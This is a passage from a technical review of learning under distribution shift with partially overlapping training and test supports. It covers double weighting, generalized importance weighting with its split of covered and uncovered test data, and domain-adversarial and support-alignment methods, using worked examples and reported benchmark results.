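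The single answers also have a weaker guarantee. With two labels, whenever the most probable label is wrong, the true label had a probability of at most 1/2 under h, so choosing the most probable label can double the error of drawing labels at random from h. On the uncovered half of the intervals, random draws are wrong on exactly 1/4 of all test inputs, while the single answers could be wrong on anywhere from none to 1/2 of them.

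### More precision for less confidence

Capping β also makes the weighted averages less noisy. If B is the largest density ratio and β is capped at C = B/√D, the error bound for n training examples falls from order B/√n to order B/√(Dn). Segovia-Martín and colleagues describe this as a D-fold increase in effective sample size.

In the earlier example of thin coverage, 1% of training inputs and half of the test inputs fall in (1,2], so B = 50. With D = 25, the cap is 10. The training weights become 0.505 on [0,1] and 10 on (1,2], and the test weights become 1 and 0.2 on the same intervals. By the formula for effective sample size, 1,000 training examples are then worth about 287 equally weighted ones instead of 40. This sevenfold gain is smaller than D because the D-fold figure compares upper bounds.

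The drawback is that the classifier is less confident on (1,2], where it multiplies its scores by 0.2. With two labels and the log loss, a score that would otherwise give 90% confidence gives 61%. The estimate is more precise because half of the test inputs count only a fifth as much in the average being estimated.

The D-fold comparison also assumes that B is finite, which rules out uncovered test inputs. With partial overlap, one can still choose a cap C directly, which gives the weighted averages an error of order C/√n.

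In practice, the learner has to estimate both sets of weights from samples. Segovia-Martín and colleagues extend kernel mean matching so that it makes the weighted training sample resemble the weighted test sample. Setting all the weights to zero would match them perfectly, so the method limits how far the test weights can move from 1:

‖α − 1‖ ≤ (1 − 1/√D) √t

where t is the number of test inputs. With D = 1, every test weight must be 1, which is ordinary kernel mean matching. For half of the test weights to be 0 and the others 1, as in the interval example, D must be at least about 11.7. A learner that sets D too low has to give positive weight to some uncovered inputs.

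Cross-validation on the training data is a poor way to choose D because it measures performance on the training distribution rather than the test distribution. Segovia-Martín and colleagues instead choose the D with the lowest worst-case risk. In their experiments on real data, the error with this D was within two percentage points of the error with the best D they tried.

### Tests of double weighting

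Segovia-Martín and colleagues ran a synthetic test with two bell-shaped clusters of points in the plane, varying the share of inputs from each. At one end of the range, 45% of training inputs and 95% of test inputs came from the left cluster. At the other, the shares were 5% and 55%. They ran 1,000 repetitions with 100 training and 100 test samples, and gave every method the exact densities. Reweighting did poorly when the left cluster was rare in training, and the robust classifier did poorly when the right cluster was rare at test time, while double weighting adapted to both situations.

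The training and test supports are the same in these settings, although the paper describes them as different, because bell curves are positive everywhere. The density ratio stays between 0.47 and 11 even when the left cluster is rare in training. A sample of 100 training examples still contains about five from that cluster and has an effective sample size of about 16. The test therefore shows that double weighting can handle regions with few training examples, but it doesn't include any regions outside the training support.

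The real-data experiments covered 21 scenarios. Sixteen used four public datasets and introduced bias by sampling cases above and below a median at different rates. The median was taken over one of the first three features or over the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most. Cases above the median had a sampling probability of 0.7 for training and 0.3 for testing. If cases below it had the complementary probabilities, the density ratio is 3/7 above the median and 7/3 below. Every case can then appear in both samples, so the supports again match. Coverage isn't very thin either, since 1,000 training examples have an effective sample size of about 570 after weighting. Segovia-Martín and colleagues say that this sampling produces supports that need not contain each other, but that can be true only of the finite samples.

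The other five scenarios are the most likely to have real partial overlap. The task in each is to classify newsgroup posts by topic, and the training and test posts come from different periods, so some words may appear in only one of the two sets.

The better of double weighting's two versions had lower error than the best of five competing methods in 13 scenarios, equal error in 4 and higher error in 4. In those last four, weighting by the relative density ratio had the lowest error or tied for it, and double weighting was only one or two percentage points worse. Outside the newsgroup tasks, double weighting's wins were also small, at one to three points.

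On the newsgroup tasks, the improvement was much larger. For posts about computers and politics-style "talk" groups, the error was 0.11, compared with 0.34 for kernel mean matching. Segovia-Martín and colleagues attribute such gains to weighting both samples. However, their appendix also reports results with D = 1, where every test weight is 1 and only the classifier differs from standard kernel mean matching:

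| Newsgroup task | Kernel mean matching | Minimax classifier, test weights all 1 | Double weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| comp vs sci | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| comp vs talk | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| rec vs sci | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| rec vs talk | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| sci vs talk | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

On average, about 85% of the improvement was present with the test weights fixed at 1, so most of it must come from the classifier and its regularisation.

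The test weights mattered more on Haberman, a set of 306 medical records. Double weighting reduced the error from 0.39–0.46 with D = 1 to 0.28–0.35. But always predicting the more common class would give an error of only about 0.24 on the full dataset. This comparison is rough because the biased test samples may have different class frequencies, but it leaves unclear whether the weights helped the classifier learn a useful pattern or only kept it from learning a bad one.

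### Several training sources

*A Unified View of Double-Weighting for Marginal Distribution Shift* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2025) extends the method to label shift, in which class frequencies change, and to training data from several sources. Each source gets its own training and test weights, all estimated jointly. Different sources can therefore contribute in different regions, whereas older methods combine them in the same proportions for every input.

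When overlap is partial, the multi-source version can cover test inputs that one source lacks, which no weighting of that source can do. If a second source in the interval example supplied labelled inputs on [2,4], it would cover the test inputs between 2 and 3, and the original source would still cover those between 1 and 2. The inputs in [0,1) and (3,4] would be surplus, so the combined problem would be a case of wider training.

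## Splitting the test data into covered and uncovered parts

Labels for the uncovered part can come from a second training source or from a small labelled sample of the test distribution. Dynamic importance weighting uses such a validation sample only to set weights. Generalized importance weighting, which Fang and colleagues proposed in the same 2023 paper as the four-case scheme, also trains the model on the validation examples that the training data don't cover.

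### Two terms that add up to the risk

The two integrals that make up the risk, one over the covered part and one over the uncovered part, are each a probability times an average. A test case is covered with probability c, so the density of test cases within the covered part is p_te / c. Dividing this by the training density gives a renormalised ratio:

w_c(x, y) = p_te(x, y | covered) / p_tr(x, y) = w(x, y) / c

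Like w, it is zero on the surplus part. The risk is then

R(f) = c · E_tr[w_c ℓ] + (1 − c) · E_te[ℓ | uncovered]

The learner can estimate the first average from weighted training examples, but needs labelled test examples from the uncovered part to estimate the second. If the training data cover every test case, c is 1, the second term disappears and the method becomes ordinary reweighting. If the supports are disjoint, only the second term remains and the model learns from the validation sample alone.

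In the partial-overlap example, training inputs lie on [0,2] and test inputs on [1,3]. The covered test inputs are uniform on [1,2] with density 1, so the ratio w_c is 2 on [1,2] and 0 on [0,1). For a model with a loss of 1 everywhere, splitting the test data gives 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1, the true risk, whereas ordinary reweighting gave 1/2.

The weights 2 and 0 also appear in the wider-training row of the first table. Setting aside the uncovered test cases leaves the test support [1,2], which lies inside the training support, so partial overlap reduces to the wider-training case. In the wider-test row, the remaining test inputs are uniform on [0,1], exactly like the training inputs, so every weight is 1. After the split, any reweighting method that works when the training support covers the test support can handle the first term.

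The second term supplies the information missing from the straight-line example, where the labels beyond 2 might continue as x² or level off at 4. With plenty of labelled examples from (2,3], the new objective gives the line 4x − 11/3 if the labels continue as x² and roughly 1.63x − 0.08 if they level off. The average squared errors are 0.09 and 0.19 respectively, lower in each case than those of the ordinary and reweighted lines.

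### An error in the published formula

In their printed objective, Fang and colleagues use the plain ratio w in the first term instead of w_c. E_tr[w ℓ] already equals the whole integral over the covered part, so multiplying it by c counts c twice. In the four-square example, a covered square has half the training probability and w = 1/2, so it contributes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of its average loss, which matches its share of the test data. The extra factor of c = 1/2 reduces this to 1/8. A model with a loss of 1 everywhere would then give an objective of 3/4 instead of 1.

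The error is in one step of the proof that the objective equals the risk. That step uses p_te as the density of test cases given that they are covered, but under the paper's definitions, p_te on the covered part is c times that density. Replacing w with w_c fixes the proof.

If no input has both covered and uncovered labels, the mistake would matter little for a model flexible enough to fit the two parts separately, because rescaling one term doesn't change the best prediction at any input. A straight line has to compromise between the parts, but the effect can still be small. In the interval example with labels that level off, the error would rise from 0.19 to 0.20. The algorithm avoids the mistake because it estimates the weights only from covered validation examples, whose density is already renormalised.

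### The algorithm

The learner doesn't know which validation examples are covered, so the algorithm has to split them first:

1. Train a network briefly on the training data, for 10 passes in the experiments.
2. Run the training and validation inputs through it and record the outputs of a hidden layer.
3. Fit a one-class support vector machine to the training outputs.
4. Use its scores to divide the validation examples into a covered set and an uncovered set.
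5. Estimate c as the covered share of the validation examples.

A one-class support vector machine learns from examples of a single kind and scores how well a new example fits with them. The version here centers a narrow bump on each of a selected set of training examples and adds up the bumps, so the score is high near training data and close to zero elsewhere.

The second stage trains the model. At each step, the algorithm draws one batch from the training data, one from the covered validation set and one from the uncovered set. It uses dynamic importance weighting to make the training losses resemble the covered validation losses, then updates the network on

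(n₁ / n_v) · (1 / n_tr) Σ ŵ_i ℓ_i + (1 / n_v) Σ ℓ_j

where n_tr is the number of training examples, n_v the number of validation examples and n₁ the number of those that are covered. The first sum is over training examples, with estimated weights ŵ_i, and the second is over uncovered validation examples.

A few validation examples can therefore have a large influence. With 20,000 training images and 20 validation images, of which 8 are covered, each uncovered validation image counts as much as 2,500 average training images.

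The support vector machine uses only the inputs, so it would not detect the change of labels at the clinic that raised its diagnostic threshold, and it would put every patient in the covered set. The hidden-layer outputs can also hide changes in the inputs if the network discards whatever distinguishes new inputs from familiar ones, and the estimate of c will then be too high.

### Tests with new digits, colours and subclasses

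Fang and colleagues had no established benchmark for wider test or partial overlap, so they built tasks from existing image collections. On MNIST, which contains small grey images of handwritten digits, they used the odd-or-even task described earlier, training on 0 to 3 and testing on 2 to 9. In a wider-test version, they tested on all ten digits, so c was 0.4. For Color-MNIST, they trained the model to name digits using only red ones, then tested it on equal numbers of red, green and blue digits. CIFAR-20 groups the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader ones. They trained on two of the five subclasses in each broad class and tested on all five.

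The validation sets had two images per test digit for MNIST and Color-MNIST, and ten per subclass (1,000 in total) for CIFAR-20. The training and test distributions differed only in their support, so the true density ratio was constant on the covered part. Performance on these tests therefore depends mainly on the split and the use of uncovered labels, and hardly at all on estimating weights.

Two simple baselines trained on the validation data alone, either from scratch or after pre-training on the training data. Others used dynamic importance weighting, with the ordinary ratio or with the relative density ratio. Adversarial alignment trains features from which a second network can't tell training inputs from test inputs. Supervised alignment instead uses the validation labels to pull the features of same-class examples together across the two datasets and push different classes apart. The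 mean test accuracies over five runs, in percent, were:

| Method | MNIST, wider test | MNIST, partial overlap | Color-MNIST, wider test | CIFAR-20, wider test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data only | 78.94 | 79.86 | 31.19 | 28.61 |
| Pre-training, then validation data | 88.31 | 86.25 | 80.40 | 42.79 |
| Dynamic importance weighting | 80.53 | 75.11 | 39.50 | 55.78 |
| Dynamic weighting, relative ratio | 81.73 | 77.11 | 39.28 | 58.02 |
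| Adversarial alignment | 87.24 | 82.92 | 64.34 | 58.12 |
| Supervised alignment | 94.37 | 88.76 | 80.13 | 60.87 |
| Generalized importance weighting | 95.16 | 90.94 | 93.87 | 59.73 |

With partial overlap, dynamic weighting did worse than training on the 16 validation images alone, even though it had those images and thousands more. If both weighting methods classified every 2 and 3 correctly, dynamic weighting was right on about 67% of the digits from 4 to 9 and generalized weighting on about 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

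The Color-MNIST results show even more clearly where ordinary reweighting fails. A model that recognised every red digit and guessed the rest would score 40%, and both versions of dynamic weighting scored just below that. Two other methods, which learn training weights by lowering the validation loss, scored 38% and 39%. Fang and colleagues also plotted the filters in the networks' first layer. With most methods, the filters relied almost entirely on the red channel, which carries little information about a green or blue digit. Training on the validation data alone produced filters that used all three channels, but there were too few images to learn good features. Only generalized weighting produced filters that used all three channels and also learned good features.

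CIFAR-20 was less favourable to generalized weighting. It gained about 4 points over dynamic weighting but under 2 over the relative ratio, and supervised alignment beat it by about 1 point. Dynamic weighting must have correctly classified at least 26% of the images from unfamiliar subclasses, even if it made no mistakes on the familiar ones, whereas guessing gives 5%. The training data evidently taught the model something about the uncovered part, so labels from that part added less.

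Only the MNIST task tested partial overlap. The experiments also omit an obvious baseline, training on a weighted sum of the training and validation losses without any split or density ratio. In the tasks where the test support is wider than the training support, the true weights are all equal, and generalized weighting differs from that baseline in only two ways. It leaves covered validation images out of the validation loss, and it uses the estimate of c to balance the two losses.

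### Label noise and class imbalance

In further experiments, the covered part needed reweighting as well. Fang and colleagues either gave 20% or 40% of the training images a wrong label, or reduced half of the classes to a tenth or a hundredth of the size of the others. The accuracies on MNIST with partial overlap were:

| Method | 20% wrong labels | 40% wrong labels | Imbalance 10:1 | Imbalance 100:1 |
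|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, then validation data | 85.08 | 83.26 | 83.44 | 82.09 |
| Dynamic importance weighting | 75.96 | 72.12 | 74.75 | 73.66 |
| Adversarial alignment | 85.32 | 58.02 | 64.30 | 50.06 |
| Supervised alignment | 88.06 | 84.00 | 83.60 | 66.31 |
| Generalized importance weighting | 91.44 | 88.84 | 90.20 | 87.14 |

Supervised alignment nearly matched generalized weighting when only the support changed, but fell 21 points behind at the highest imbalance. Generalized weighting also had the highest accuracy in all the wider-test versions of these experiments. It led the next-best method by 7 to 10 points on Color-MNIST and by 2 to 4 points on CIFAR-20, where it now beat supervised alignment too.

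The imbalance results don't test the split, however, because Fang and colleagues used the whole validation set in both terms and fixed the estimate of c at 0.5. They did this to make full use of the few examples from rare classes. The second term then averages over all validation examples and has weight 1/2, so uncovered cases contribute only half their true share of the risk through that term. This cruder objective still reached 90.20% at an imbalance of 10:1, close to the full method's 90.94% without imbalance. Getting some uncovered labels into training seems to matter more than getting the proportions exactly right.

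### Errors in the split

On the three wider-test tasks, the support vector machine's scores formed two separate peaks, and any threshold between them split the data correctly. For MNIST, such a threshold put 8 of the 20 validation images in the covered set, so the estimate of c was 0.4, its true value.

That precision comes partly from using a fixed number of images per digit in the validation set. If 16 images were drawn at random with c = 1/4, the number of covered images would typically vary by about 1.7 around its mean of 4. Even with a perfect split, the estimate of c would then often be as low as 0.14 or as high as 0.36.

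To see how much mistakes matter, Fang and colleagues deliberately moved a random share of validation images to the wrong set. The accuracies below are for MNIST with noisy training labels:

| Share moved | Uncovered to covered, 20% noise | Uncovered to covered, 40% noise | Covered to uncovered, 20% noise | Covered to uncovered, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.60 | 93.74 | 94.60 | 93.74 |
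| 10% | 94.54 | 94.04 | 94.76 | 93.66 |
| 30% | 92.09 | 92.38 | 94.62 | 92.78 |
| 50% | 88.98 | 88.83 | 94.03 | 92.25 |
| 70% | 86.76 | 85.94 | 93.55 | 90.53 |

The difference between the two directions follows from the formula for the risk. If a random tenth of the covered examples move to the uncovered set, the first term loses a tenth of its weight and the second term gains the same cases. The two terms still sum to the risk, but more of it now depends on a few validation examples. If uncovered examples move to the covered set, they drop out of the second term, and the first term can't replace them because no training example resembles them. If every example is in the covered set, the method reduces to dynamic importance weighting.

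Moving covered examples did more harm when the training labels were noisier. A likely reason is that there are then more mislabelled images to identify using the weights, and with 70% of the covered images gone, only two or three remain to estimate the weights from.

An analyst who is unsure of the threshold should therefore set it so that doubtful examples count as uncovered. In these experiments the scores formed two separate peaks, so no examples were doubtful. But if a population shifts gradually, as with two overlapping bell curves, the scores may have no gap.

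### Demands on the validation data

The method needs labeled validation data drawn from exactly the test distribution, a requirement Fang and colleagues call restrictive. If the validation inputs in the interval example came only from [1,2.5], the procedure would estimate c as 2/3 instead of 1/2 without detecting the error, and the model would have no labels beyond 2.5.

The validation set must not be very small either. Accuracy improved when it grew from 10 to 20 images, whereas doubling the training set from 10,000 to 20,000 images made little difference. In the MNIST task with partial overlap, 12 images represent three quarters of the test distribution. If a fixed model classifies 80% of the uncovered digits correctly, its error rate estimated from 12 random images and multiplied by that three-quarters share has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

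Training on those 12 images makes matters worse, because a network can memorise them. Their loss is then a poor measure of performance on other uncovered cases, and so a poor guide to when to stop training. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this reuse could cause unnoticed overfitting and make the model look better on the uncovered part than it is. They avoid this problem in their reported accuracies by using separate test images, but someone with only the validation set would need to hold back some of its labels to do the same.

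### Later work

Most later work has developed the reweighting term and left the split aside. Fang and colleagues' 2026 paper on accelerated dynamic weighting returns to the assumption that the training support covers the test support. They remark that researchers usually evaluate importance weighting under controlled shifts, where the weights can be estimated reliably. The accelerated method could still be useful inside generalized weighting, since the first term accepts any reweighting method and the accelerated one performed much better with only ten validation images.

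Two papers apply importance weighting to language models. In *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025) use it for alignment, which means training a model to behave as people prefer. *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve* (2024) weights the data that a model generates for its own further training. It uses results from dynamic weighting, not the split into covered and uncovered parts.

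The closest successor removes the split altogether. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, minimise

β · (test loss) + (1 − β) · (reweighted training loss)

and choose β with validation data. If the weights are the plain density ratio, this equals the covered part of the risk plus β times the uncovered part. The objective therefore undercounts uncovered cases whenever β is below 1, but the learner never has to decide which cases those are. In practice the method uses the relative density ratio, which keeps the weights bounded.

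It also works with weaker labels. The learner gets two sets of inputs and knows only the share of positive examples in each, such as 80% and 20%. Subtracting a quarter of the second set's average loss from the first set's cancels the negative examples and leaves three quarters of the average loss over positive ones. A similar subtraction gives the average loss over negative examples, and the two averages together give the risk. An earlier paper, *Importance-weighted Positive-unlabeled Learning for Distribution Shift Adaptation* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2025), handled the special case where the learner has some known positive examples and a set of unlabelled ones.

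The 2026 experiments include the baseline that was missing from the tests of generalized weighting. They used 5,000 training inputs and 100 to 300 test inputs, with partially overlapping classes. On MNIST, for instance, training used the digits 0 to 5 and testing the digits 4 to 9. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Test sample only | Training data only | Both, without weights | Both, with weights |
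|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74.2 | 58.8 | 73.9 | 74.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95.3 | 91.6 | 95.5 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.3 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 82.9 |

The estimated weights on MNIST were high for training digits that also occur in the test data and low for those that don't, as they should be. But using them improved accuracy by less than one point over mixing the two losses without weights. Kumagai and colleagues also tried first guessing the individual labels and then applying an importance-weighting method for labelled data, for which they cite the 2023 paper on generalized weighting. This two-step approach was slightly more accurate on MNIST, at 75.2%, and about one point less accurate on CIFAR-10. These results may not carry over to ordinary labelled data, where the density ratio is easier to estimate than with labels this weak.

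## Matching the two domains in a learned representation

Generalized weighting needs labels for some of the uncovered test cases. Another family of methods uses only unlabelled test inputs and tries to eliminate the uncovered part of the test support by learning features in which the training and test supports coincide. In this literature, the training distribution is called the source domain and the test distribution the target domain.

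### Fooling a domain classifier

The best-known method is domain-adversarial training, which served as the adversarial baseline in the tests of generalized weighting. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced it, and Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, extended it. The network has three parts:

- a feature extractor φ, which turns an input x into a list of numbers z = φ(x)
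- a label classifier h, which predicts the label from z
- a domain classifier g, which guesses from z whether the input came from the training or the test data

The domain classifier learns to lower its own loss, L_dom. The other two parts minimise

E_tr[ℓ(h(φ(x)), y)] − κ · L_dom

where κ sets the strength of the second term. The extractor therefore keeps features that help predict training labels and removes those that reveal the domain. A "gradient reversal" layer between the extractor and the domain classifier makes this easy to implement. It leaves the features unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the error signal by a negative number on the way back.

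Matching the domains is justified by the earlier bound, in which test error is at most the training error plus the distance d between the input distributions plus λ, the lowest total error of any one model on the two domains. Ganin and colleagues estimate the distance as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the domain classifier's error rate. In the partial-overlap example, with training inputs on [0,2] and test inputs on [1,3], the best domain classifier can only guess on [1,2], so ε is 1/4 and the distance is 1. If the features carry no information about the domain, ε is 1/2 and the distance is 0.

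Matching can work even when the raw supports are disjoint. In one common benchmark, the training images are plain handwritten digits and the test images are digits laid over colour photographs. Johansson and colleagues report that earlier studies reached over 55% accuracy by training on the plain digits alone, over 80% with unlabelled test images added, and over 95% with labelled ones.

However, several feature maps can match the domains equally well. Suppose that on the training interval the label is 1 below 0.5 and 0 elsewhere. Two extractors leave inputs from 1 to 3 unchanged, but one adds 2 to every input x below 1 and the other replaces it with 3 − x. Both make the training and test features uniform on [1,3], and both allow zero training error. A classifier that fits the training labels assigns label 1 to test inputs between 2 and 2.5 under the first extractor, and to those between 2.5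 and 3 under the second. The two classifiers disagree on the whole uncovered part, from 2 to 3, so their test errors add up to at least 1/2. Matching applies labels from the surplus part to the uncovered part, but the objective doesn't determine which label goes where.

### Errors forced by equal feature distributions

Equal feature distributions can also make errors unavoidable. Suppose two classes, positive and negative, are equally common in training, but 90% of test cases are positive. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them predicts "positive" for the same share q of cases in each. Its training error is at least |q − 0.5| and its test error is at least |q − 0.9|, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.4.

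*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) proves this for a model with no training error and tests these class proportions on synthetic data. Domain-adversarial training averaged 59.1% test accuracy, close to the 60% limit for a model with perfect training accuracy. Ordinary training without matching reached 89.4%.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a lower bound that also covers imperfect matching:

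training error + test error ≥ 1/2 · (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))²

The bound holds when the label distance is at least as large as the feature distance. d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for disjoint ones. For the 50/50 and 90/10 example with matched features, the bound is about 0.07, much weaker than 0.4.

Matching can fail even when the class proportions agree. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, training inputs are uniform on [−1,0] with label 1 in the upper half, and test inputs are uniform on [1,2] with label 1 in the lower half. A rule that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is right everywhere. Adding 1 to the training inputs and subtracting 1 from the test inputs makes both uniform on [0,1], but the labels are now opposite at every point, so the training and test error rates of any classifier that uses the shifted inputs add up to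 1. The lower bound is 0 because the labels are balanced in both domains, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't tight.

They also ran domain-adversarial training on four pairs of digit datasets with different class frequencies. Test accuracy rose quickly in the first ten iterations and then gradually declined, while training accuracy kept improving.

The same counting argument applies to classes that exist in only one domain. With several classes, the two error rates add up to at least half the sum of the absolute differences in class shares. If training covers ten digits equally and the test data contain only five of them, the minimum is 1/2. Wu and colleagues tested this case by training on MNIST and testing on USPS, another set of handwritten digits. When the test data contained only digits 0 to 4, domain-adversarial training reached 50.0% accuracy and ordinary training 74.3%.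 With only digits 5 to 9, the accuracies were 28.2% and 59.5%.

Suppose the classes overlap partially, with A and B in equal shares in the training data and B and C in equal shares in the test data. A classifier that may answer "unknown" could make no errors by labeling A and B correctly and rejecting every C. With matched features, however, it would reject the same share of examples in both domains, so rejecting every C would mean rejecting at least half of the training examples too. Its training and test error rates would again add up to at least 1/2.

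### Lost information and an error nobody can measure

The earlier bound doesn't rule out these failures because λ depends on the features. Johansson and colleagues prove that restricting a model to features can lower the distance d but never λ, which the learner can't measure. A feature map that merges different inputs can also violate the covariate shift assumption, since the two domains may contain the merged inputs in different proportions.

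They propose a bound that separates what the learner can measure from what it can't:

R(h∘φ) ≤ E_tr[w_ε ℓ] + M · d_supp + η

The weight w_ε is the density ratio of the features where their training density is at least ε, and 1 elsewhere. M is the largest possible loss. The support term d_supp is the total amount by which the test density exceeds the training density where the latter is below ε. The last term, η, is the extra test loss that arises because the same features can have different labels in the two domains. It is zero if the feature map is invertible.

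In the partial-overlap example, with a loss of at most 1 and any ε up to 1/2, the raw inputs give d_supp = 1/2 and η = 0. Either of the two feature maps above reduces d_supp to 0, but η can then be as large as 1/2. The learner can measure d_supp but not η, so after the mapping it can no longer measure the possible error.

To rule out this error, the learner must assume that the matched features predict labels in the same way in both domains. Assuming only that some feature map matches the domains and predicts every label isn't enough, because training may find a different map, such as the wrong coordinate in the earlier example of the square.

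Johansson and colleagues trained on all ten MNIST digits and removed more and more digits from the test data. Ordinary training should do well when the training data covers more than the test data, but domain-adversarial training got steadily worse. They then froze its features and fitted a new classifier with test labels. The new classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained fully on test labels, so the features still held most of the information needed to classify the digits. Here, accuracy fell mainly because matching had given test digits features that the original classifier assigned to other digits.

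### Weaker goals for unequal supports

If the test features lie inside the training support, a classifier with no training error can be right on the test data even when the densities differ. Wu and colleagues therefore ask only that

p_te(z) / p_tr(z) ≤ 1 + β for every feature value z

With β = 0, this is exact matching. In the 50/50 and 90/10 example, a perfect classifier needs β to be at least 0.9/0.5 − 1 = 0.8. Their objective replaces the usual distance between domains with one that is zero whenever the ratio is at most 1 + β. One version sorts each batch of training features by how much they resemble test features and keeps the top 1/(1 + β).

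This goal still allows a class to be mapped to the wrong place, so they add conditions under which zero training error guarantees zero test error. The test inputs must form connected clusters, each with a single label and each overlapping the training support. For example, the training data might contain small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the test data medium-sized and large ones. The feature map must also be continuous and leave a gap between the training classes. A continuous map can't split a connected cluster across a gap, so the label in the overlap extends to the rest of the cluster. In the interval example, the two misleading feature maps fail the gap condition because features with different labels touch.

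On the synthetic data, all five versions of the method scored at least 99.5% with β = 4. On real USPS digits, the sorting version with β = 4 scored 81.0% for digits 0 to 4, nearly 7 points above ordinary training, but 60.8% for digits 5 to 9, only about 1 point above it.

Tong, Garipov and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Support Alignment*, go further and match only the supports. They minimise

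E_tr[distance from z to the test support] + E_te[distance from z to the training support]

For the partial-overlap intervals, each term is 1/4. The sum is zero exactly when the supports match, even if the densities differ. The paper also shows that this sum is the limit of a two-sided version of relaxed alignment as β grows without bound.

Measuring distances to a support is hard with many features, but their main theorem reduces the problem to one dimension. The best domain classifier outputs p_tr/(p_tr + p_te), which is 1 where only training features occur, 0 where only test features occur, and strictly between 0 and 1 where both occur. If both densities stay within fixed positive limits on their supports, the feature supports match exactly when the supports of these outputs match. The algorithm therefore pulls each output towards the nearest output from the other domain. It also stores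 1,000 past outputs from each domain, because comparing only small batches also pushes the densities to match.

A third approach corrects the class proportions before matching. Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues, in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, assume that features exist whose distribution within each class is the same in both domains:

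p_tr(z | y) = p_te(z | y) for every class y

If generalized label shift holds, the training and test error rates of any classifier on the learned features add up to at most twice its error rate on its worst training class. The algorithm weights each training example by w_y, the test share of its class divided by the training share. It then matches the weighted training features to the test features.

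The weights w can be estimated without test labels. Let C be the table giving the fraction of training examples with each combination of predicted and true class, and let μ be the fraction of test inputs the classifier assigns to each class. Under generalized label shift, C w = μ. In the 50/50 and 90/10 example, a classifier that is right on 80% of each class labels 74% of test inputs positive. Solving for w then gives the correct weights, 1.8 and 0.2.

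Tachet des Combes and colleagues removed 70% of the training examples from half the digit classes. Average accuracy was 83.2% for plain domain-adversarial training, 92.5% with estimated weights and 94.5% with the true weights. They report the best test accuracy reached during each run, which someone without test labels couldn't identify. This probably inflates the result for plain domain-adversarial training most, since its accuracy declined as training continued.

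Tong and colleagues compared all three approaches on USPS digits for training and MNIST for testing. Training classes were balanced, and test classes became increasingly unequal. At the highest level, the most common digit was 100 times as frequent as the rarest. The median accuracies over five runs, averaged over classes, were:

| Method | Balanced | Mild imbalance | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
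| No adaptation | 71.9 | 72.9 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 97.8 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 57.8 |
| Relaxed alignment, β = 4 | 87.4 | 94.9 | 86.8 | 81.5 |
| Class-weighted alignment | 97.5 | 95.7 | 86.5 | 74.4 |
| Support alignment | 94.1 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 90.4 |

The limit on relaxed alignment may explain part of its decline. At the severe level, the most common digit makes up about 64% of the test data but only 10% of the training data, so a perfect classifier needs a β of at least 5.4.

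Support alignment performs worse than domain-adversarial training when the classes are balanced. On VisDA, which uses synthetic images for training and real ones for testing, it scored about 65%, compared with about 75% for domain-adversarial training. With severe class imbalance, support alignment scored higher, at about 52% compared with about 43%.

Every class in this comparison occurs in both domains, so it doesn't test private classes, which occur in only one. The methods can handle classes found only in the training data. Relaxed alignment can leave them unmatched, class weighting gives them zero weight, and Tong and colleagues suggest keeping only one of their two distance terms. But a class found only in the test data has no valid weight, and the other two methods would pull its features onto those of some training class. The learner has to set such cases aside before matching the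 domains.

### The four cases as label sets

The adaptation literature has its own names for the four cases when the supports are sets of classes:

| Case | Private training classes | Private test classes | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | no | no | closed-set |
| Wider training | yes | no | partial |
| Wider test | no | yes | open-set |
| Partial overlap | yes | yes | open-partial |

*CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses set notation to define the last setting as one where the label sets share some classes but neither contains the other. In universal domain adaptation, the learner must classify examples from the shared classes and label everything else "unknown", without information about which row applies.

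These names describe only the labels. Matching plain digits with digits on photographs is a closed-set problem even though their input supports are disjoint. A universal method therefore has to decide whether an unfamiliar image shows a new class or a familiar class in a new style.

### Finding shared classes and rejecting private ones

Most universal methods score each test input and reject those whose scores fail a threshold. The Universal Adaptation Network, an early example, uses entropy to measure the classifier's uncertainty. According to *E-MLNet* (2025), the network weights examples by this uncertainty during adversarial matching, so that likely private examples have less influence. Later methods combine several uncertainty measures, cluster the test data, or mix features from the two domains to imitate unknown classes.

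At the start of training, shared and unknown examples have similar weights, so matching can pull many unknown examples onto known classes, and these early mistakes can persist. Progressive methods therefore begin with the clearest cases. Li, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe one called Separate to Adapt in *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation*. The method first measures how much each test input resembles each training class, then trains a known-or-unknown classifier on the inputs with very high and very low similarity.

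Li and colleagues' method follows a similar progression. It gives provisional labels to the test inputs with its most confident predictions, then matches the joint distribution of features and labels for the shared classes, using a chi-squared divergence. In their tests on six image datasets, it performed better than 24 other methods. They also derive the method from an upper bound on test error, but the bound is hard to use as a guarantee because its right-hand side includes the test losses on shared and unknown classes, which together make up the test risk. The algorithm has to estimate both losses from its own provisional labels.

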